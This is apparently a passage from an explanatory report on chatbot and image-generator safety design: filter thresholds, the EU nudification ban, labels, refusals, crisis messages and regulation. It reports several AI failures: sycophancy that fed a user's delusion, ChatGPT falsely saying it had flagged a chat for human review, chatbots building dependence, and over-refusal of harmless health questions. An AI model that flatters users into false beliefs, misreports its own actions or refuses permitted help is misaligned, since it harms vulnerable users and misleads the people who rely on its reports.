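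Lowering the threshold from high to medium blocks 40 more harmful requests and 450 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile if letting a harmful request through is at least 11 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Going from medium to low blocks only 15 more harmful requests and another 3,500 harmless ones, so letting a harmful request through would have to be at least 233 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

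If one request in ten were harmful and the filter's error rates stayed the same, the low threshold would block only about two more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stopped. A team therefore needs to estimate how often people try to misuse its product, as well as how bad the misuse would be.

In Microsoft's training exercise, students ask a model, "What should I do if I cut myself?" The model should answer with the default filter, but the strictest filter may wrongly block the question because it could refer to self-harm. A health assistant with the strictest filter might refuse first-aid advice to someone who accidentally cut themselves, and might also turn away people who mention self-harm because they want help.

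Customers can set separate thresholds for prompts and replies. This suits the health assistant, because a frightened parent's question may contain alarming words even though the right answer is harmless. The team could accept more of these questions and filter the answers more strictly.

Microsoft recommends starting with a restrictive filter and relaxing it after testing. This is sensible before launch, when wrongful refusals affect only testers, but after launch a strict filter can hurt patients too.

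### When to block outright

A hard block makes the most sense when the harm is severe and permanent, since a wrongly refused user can usually ask someone else. The case for a block is even stronger when the harm would fall on a third party, who would never see a warning. Most harm in the incident databases falls on third parties.

The block also needs to be narrow enough that few people with good reasons for asking lose anything important. Blocking every question about overdoses would be too broad, because patients often worry that they have taken too much. Even a question about hiding medicine in food might come from someone caring for a relative with dementia.

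Sexualized images of real people are a much clearer case. A nudification app turns a photo of a clothed person into a realistic naked picture. The victim usually isn't the user, and nobody can reliably remove the picture once it has spread. Very few people have a legitimate need to make such a picture.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

In 2026, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced nudes of people without their consent. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* reports that global outrage followed and that the European Union then reached a deal to ban such tools. The ban, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has applied since December 2, 2026. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

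The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell or launch a system intended for either purpose. It also may not launch a general image generator that lacks adequate safeguards if people could foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it.

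A general image generator therefore isn't illegal just because its model could produce these pictures, but it needs an effective block. The regulation's introductory text lists possible safeguards, including training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse, and acting on reports. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

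An ordinary content filter can't apply the ban by itself. The sexual category in Microsoft's filter mainly grades how explicit an image is, while the ban depends on whether the person is identifiable and has consented. Microsoft also screens image prompts for depictions of public figures, but that doesn't protect private individuals, such as a classmate. Most products could refuse to add realistic nudity to any photo of a person. Some consenting adults would lose a feature, but the product wouldn't have to determine whether the person in the photo had consented.

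The regulation allows intimate images with consent, for example in medical simulations. For systems intended to produce such images, it calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person in the picture, and a box ticked by the person who uploads the photo is clearly not enough.

Yet the only safeguard on the most popular nudifier sites was a checkbox where users confirmed that they had consent. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports an audit with Benjamin Shultz that found most of the biggest sites still accessible in at least two EU countries on the day the ban took effect. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading sites were accessible. The researchers uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to all ten. Eight removed some of her clothing, and six undressed her completely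 without payment.

The test picture showed an invented woman, so the test didn't produce an illegal image of an identifiable person. But a site that relies on a checkbox can't verify whether the woman in a picture is real. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

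A hard block works only if the operator wants it to, and nudification sites exist to produce the images it would stop. Regulators therefore have to act outside the interface. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announces fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps from spreading through their services.

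Some of the underlying tools are easy to obtain as well. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's tests of image tools on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Seven of the nine top tools undressed a woman when given a plain prompt, and only 3% of tools had any moderation. A company's block can keep its own product from contributing to the abuse, but it has no effect on these tools.

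Removing images afterwards is a poor substitute for blocking their creation. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men to sexual deepfakes, but they did not find fake nudes of all 50. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online, and pages about 22 members placed a link to a nudification tool beside their portrait or biography. Many of the other results were search listings, some of which may never have led to an image.

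Shultz and colleagues argue that the older EU rules failed because they applied only after the harm was done and relied on victims to find and report the images. A "report this image" button in an AI product has the same weakness. The victim may never have heard of the product, and by the time she finds the image, other people have seen it.

### Labels on AI-generated media

Labels are a weaker alternative to blocking. Since August 2, 2026, EU rules have required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The labels are for people, and the marks help software detect AI content.

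Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that systems already on the market had until December 2 to add the marks. The maximum fine for not adding them is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, less than half the maximum for breaking the nudification ban.

The difference in fines makes sense, because a label can prevent only harms that depend on deception. If a fake video shows a politician confessing to a crime, a clear label may keep viewers from believing it, which protects the politician, a third party. Viewers can also learn from a label that a nude is fake, but the woman in it has still lost control of her likeness, and her colleagues may pass it around. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that being transparent about such images "is not nearly enough".

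Even against deception, a label works only if people notice it and take it seriously. Labels could also make unlabeled fakes more convincing, the same problem as with redaction tools. They are reasonable for media such as satire and advertising, where a block would stop too many legitimate uses.

### Refusing less and answering part of the question

Companies have tried to make their models refuse fewer harmless requests. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that it had cut unnecessary refusals by 45% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by encouraging the model to give safe, helpful responses to ambiguous prompts. The figure is hard to interpret without the original refusal rate. A 45% cut would take a rate of 10% to 5.5%, but it would take a rate of 1% to 0.55%, a change few users would notice. Anthropic also says it kept strong safeguards against harmful content, but it doesn't report how many harmful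 answers got through before and after the change.

That second number matters because fewer refusals can mean more bad answers. This may be one reason for the rise in high-risk health answers that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found.

OpenAI trained its earlier models mainly to comply with a request or refuse it, depending on how harmful the request looked. In August 2025, with GPT-5, it switched to a method it calls safe completions, which trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits on the answer itself. The model can then give a partial answer when a question has both harmless and harmful uses.

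Suppose someone asks the health assistant, "How much labetalol is too much?" It could respond in three ways:

| Response | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Hard block | "I can't help with that" |
| Partial answer | The maximum daily dose from the leaflet, the signs of an overdose and the emergency number |
| Full answer | All of this, plus the amount likely to kill an adult |

The partial answer gives a pregnant woman who has taken an extra tablet everything she needs, without revealing the fatal amount to a poisoner. The block gives neither of them an answer, and the woman may lose time looking elsewhere.

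Partial answers carry a risk that blocks avoid, because the system has to decide which part is safe and a mistake releases something dangerous. The assistant should say that it has left something out, or the user may think the answer is complete. Google PAIR warns against explaining too much, so a short statement such as "I don't give fatal amounts" is enough.

Some requests have no safe part. An assistant can explain an overdose without giving the fatal amount, but no part of a fake nude is acceptable, so an image generator can at most offer a different edit, such as a new background.

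A product can also use its filter to steer a reply instead of stopping it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that monitor conversations for particular kinds of misuse. If one detects a possible attempt to create spam or malware, the system can add instructions that change how Claude responds. Anthropic says it blocks Claude's response entirely only in "a narrow set of cases". It can also warn or ban an account after a pattern of violations, which affects that user without making the model refuse others.

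Steering can use a lower threshold than blocking because wrongly steering a request does less damage than wrongly blocking it. In the invented example, the health assistant could block requests that reach the high threshold and steer those that reach only the low one. It would block 40 harmful requests and only 50 harmless ones, and give more cautious answers to another 55 harmful requests and 3,950 harmless ones. Some of the 55 harmful requests might still produce a dangerous answer, so the team would need to test how well the steering works before relaxing the block.

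## Crisis messages, reminders and age limits for distress and dependence

A filter that blocks or steers replies checks one exchange at a time, but some psychological harm builds up over many conversations. Suppose the pregnant woman talks to the health assistant every night for two months about her fear that the baby is ill. The answers are kind and accurate, but by the end she has stopped confiding in her sister. Citations wouldn't help, because no answer was false, and blocking the replies would leave her, the person at risk, alone with the problem.

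Microsoft's severity scale for self-harm shows why simply blocking messages is a poor response to distress. Its example of low-severity text is from someone struggling with thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide, who asks for useful advice. A filter set to the low threshold would block this message. The default medium threshold would let it through, but could block a user who writes that she wants to die, because the medium level includes wishes and personal experiences of suicide. By contrast, "you're the only one I can talk to" would presumably count as safe, because it doesn't mention self-harm.

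When a message about self-harm is flagged, the health assistant should therefore offer help and keep talking. It can still filter its own replies strictly.

### Dependence and false beliefs

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort so heavily that it displaces other people or becomes painful to give up. It differs from overreliance because it can occur even when all the chatbot's answers are correct. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, found that emotional dependence co-occurred with relational harm 25 times, the third-highest count among the patterns it recorded. One participant talked several times with a chatbot called Psychologist about a girl he liked, then kept going back to it for guidance.

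Chatbots appeal to people partly because they are always available and have no needs of their own. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines accounts relevant to teenagers, quotes one that praises companions "who never ask for anything in return". But some users felt guilty about leaving the chatbot or starting a relationship offline.

*CoMPASS* (2026) tests how models reinforce one-sided attachment over many turns. It separates this behavior from sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. For example, a model that agrees with a wrong sum is sycophantic but isn't forming a bond, while one that offers more intimacy than the user asked for may be forming a bond even if it says nothing false.

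Sycophancy can also strengthen false beliefs. In May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged a man named Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyzes the transcripts, which cover nearly a month and more than a million words.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra et al., 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a sycophantic chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational user into a delusion. In the model, reducing hallucinations wasn't enough to prevent this. Telling users about sycophancy made it less likely but didn't eliminate it.

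A chatbot could do this using only true statements. In an invented example, a woman thinks there is a 1% chance (odds of 1 to 99) that her clinic is hiding a test result. Half of the relevant facts would each double those odds, and the other half would each halve them. If the chatbot mentioned both kinds equally, she would stay at about 1%. But if it mentioned only facts that fit her suspicion, and she took them for a fair sample, ten of them, all of which could be accurately cited, would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and leave her about 91% sure.

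### What triggers each measure

Products respond to distress and dependence in several ways, and the measures differ most in what sets them off.

| Measure | Trigger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis-line message | The user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm | Misses people who don't say so |
| Handover to a human or trusted contact | Software or a reviewer judges the danger serious, or the user asks | Needs someone to answer, and may expose a private chat |
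| Break reminder | Time spent in a conversation | Ignores what the conversation is about |
| Reminder that the chatbot is AI | The start of a chat, or elapsed time | Most users of companions already know |
| Parental controls | A parent links an account to the child's | The child can use another account or product |
| Age check | A stated or estimated age | Misjudges some people, and may require an identity document |
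| Closing a feature to minors | An age below the limit | Removes any benefits too |

A chatbot can offer a handover to a human that doesn't exist. When Brooks realized what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it, and it replied that it had marked the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to do this. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team, which sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. A health assistant that offers a handover to a human should state who will answer and how soon, and its builders should test whether its replies promise anything else.

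Another risk, according to *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, is that chatbots may postpone referral to a human as a patient's depression gets worse. A user who has named a trusted contact, such as her sister, could reach that person with one tap. Alerting the contact automatically is riskier, because the contact might be a partner the user is afraid of.

### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, roughly those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. New York has a similar law, and WUWM (2026) reports that both states want companies to add reminders. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, imposes a broader but less demanding duty.

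| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users it is AI | If a reasonable person could be misled, and always for known minors | At the start, and at least every three hours in a long conversation | Unless it is obvious |
| Break reminder | At least every three hours for known minors | None | None |
| Crisis protocol | Required, with referral to crisis services | Required, with referral to crisis services | Not part of Article 50 |

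The California law requires the company to publish its protocol, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*. The company must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. The law firm Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025) suggests telling users that they are talking to AI even when many would realize it anyway.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, starting in July 2027. The number won't show whether anyone called the hotline, and a company that gets better at detecting distress will report more referrals.

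The California rule requires a reminder only after three hours of continuing interaction, far longer than most teenagers are likely to spend on ChatGPT in one sitting. OpenAI says that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A teenager who confides in a chatbot for ten minutes every night would never see the reminder. It is better suited to companion apps, because people use them for longer. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, reports that people spend nearly four times as long with AI companions as with other chatbots.

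California's duties towards minors also depend on the company knowing that a user is a minor, and a company that never checks ages may rarely know. OpenAI says it estimates users' ages and gives the more protective version to anyone it isn't sure about, according to Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026). That default protects more teenagers but restricts some adults until they prove their age.

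### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also argue that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to build dependence, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents or friends what they have told the chatbot.

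OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and safeguards in the model. It had also launched ChatGPT for Teens in August. The company wants industry-wide rules. It requires users to be at least 13 and those under 18 to have a parent's permission. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity.

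The courts haven't ruled on these allegations, but OpenAI's usage figures are weak evidence against them. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework can also use it for comfort, and an average of 15 minutes could include a small group who spend hours on it.

Texas sued nine days later. WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026) reports that the state wants a ban on ChatGPT for minors, independent safety reviews and $10,000 per violation. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that Elon Musk, a competitor of OpenAI, is backing the attorney general's campaign for the US Senate. Musk's support is a reason to be careful about the state's motives, but it doesn't affect whether the claims are true.

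For a product team, safety claims matter as much as the list of harms. A company that advertises a crisis message or a teen mode as protection should have evidence that the feature works.

### Closing chat to minors

Character.AI took the strictest approach to minors, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it limited their open-ended chat to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit. Minors would still be able to use other features, such as making stories and videos. The company also said it would introduce age checks.

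Unlike a reminder, closing a feature guarantees that it won't deepen a teenager's attachment. It also cuts off teenagers who are already attached, so reducing their time gradually was sensible. Some of them may have moved to another chatbot. A US Senate bill from the same month would address this by banning AI companions for minors everywhere, as Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports.

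A health assistant has less reason to shut minors out. A 15-year-old with a question about contraception may have nobody else she is willing to ask. The team could let the assistant answer her question but leave out features that make it feel like a friend, such as a human-looking profile picture or messages asking her to come back.

### How many users are in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups may overlap. The estimates depend on what OpenAI's software could detect, and they don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse.

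Such low rates make false alarms a serious problem. Suppose the health assistant has 100,000 weekly users, of whom 150 are suicidal. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so about one flag in eight would be right. That is acceptable if the flag adds a hotline number under the answer, since a user who doesn't need it can ignore it, but it would be a poor basis for calling someone's parents or the police.

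### How chatbots respond

The text a model writes around a crisis message can also weaken the message's effect. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis of real conversations in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. All the users were delusional, so the analysis can't show how often chatbots do this in general.

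*Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared six models in conversations with distressed and delusional users. Of the replies that gave emotional support to a delusional user, 73% to 81% were unsafe for the open-source models, compared with less than 5% for the two proprietary models. A reply can therefore be both supportive and safe, and a team's choice of model may matter more than the wording of its banner.

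The researchers separated three kinds of sycophancy: giving emotional affirmation, hedging instead of offering clear guidance, and accepting the user's premises without challenge. Only accepting premises had a different relationship to safety in delusional conversations than in conversations about distress alone. They describe each unchallenged turn as adding to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder for the model to step in later. For example, an assistant that has agreed for three weeks that a clinic is hiding something can't easily recommend that clinic's crisis nurse.

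### Whether reminders help or backfire

Telling people that they are talking to AI is most justified when they don't already know. The European Commission argues in its guidance that the notice helps people make informed decisions and avoid relying too much on chatbots, according to News Decoder's *How hard can it be to break up with a bot?*. The article also cites a 2017 review of 66 studies of warning labels on products such as cigarettes and alcohol. People noticed and understood the labels, but there was less evidence that the labels changed their behavior.

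People who seek out an AI companion usually know it is a chatbot. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argue that mandatory reminders of this probably won't help these users much and could make isolated people more distressed. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their February 2026 paper. The paper is an opinion piece rather than an experiment, so it shows only that the harm is plausible.

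One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* illustrates their worry. The participant was sad about confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". The participant already knew the AI wasn't human, and knowing this was part of what hurt. A reminder every three hours would repeat this fact without giving the participant anyone else to talk to.

Timing probably matters too. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* says that a reminder may do more damage when someone is using the chatbot out of loneliness, and less when the conversation is less emotional. A fixed timer would show the reminder in both cases. Where the law allows, the health assistant could state that it is AI at the start of each chat and, at emotional moments, suggest that the user call their sister instead of repeating the reminder.

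The evidence for break reminders has a similar gap. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, describes a randomized study lasting several weeks. Heavy or emotionally expressive use was associated with greater emotional reliance and loneliness, while some other kinds of use brought short-term relief. But loneliness may also lead people to chat more, so the association doesn't show that interrupting them would make them less lonely.

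A team that waited for complaints would hear very few, because users can't be expected to notice the problem themselves. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a Stanford study in which participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as equally objective, but trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again.

### Tracking the whole conversation

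Crisis banners are worth showing because a hotline number may save someone who is ready to call. But critics can fairly object that one message won't undo weeks of reinforcement. A banner also appears only after a user's message indicates danger, and Brooks's messages about saving the world might never have triggered one.

A product could instead follow how a conversation develops. *AI Psychosis* (2026) tests a simple version, in which software scores how delusional the user's latest message is and the model receives the score with an instruction to respond accordingly. GPT-5 played the users, imitating the writing of real people. The method is easy to add to a product, but simulated users can't show whether a real patient would be safer. Adler reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The company therefore had a way to detect at least some of the problem,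 though it is unclear whether anyone was using it on his account at the time.

Tracking reduces users' privacy, because the product has to remember what they said and judge their state of mind from it. If people review the flagged chats, users also lose confidentiality. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A score is sensitive even without the chat it is based on. Character.AI's chats were put up for sale in a bankruptcy, and few patients would want a record of their possible delusions to be offered for sale in the same way.

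The health assistant could limit the damage by keeping a short-lived score instead of the transcript, and by bringing in a human reviewer only when there are signs of immediate danger. If the score rises, the assistant can stop agreeing with the user's suspicions and mention evidence against them. If it keeps rising, the assistant can suggest someone she knows or a professional. She should know about the monitoring before she first confides in the assistant, because someone who discovers it later may stop saying how she feels.
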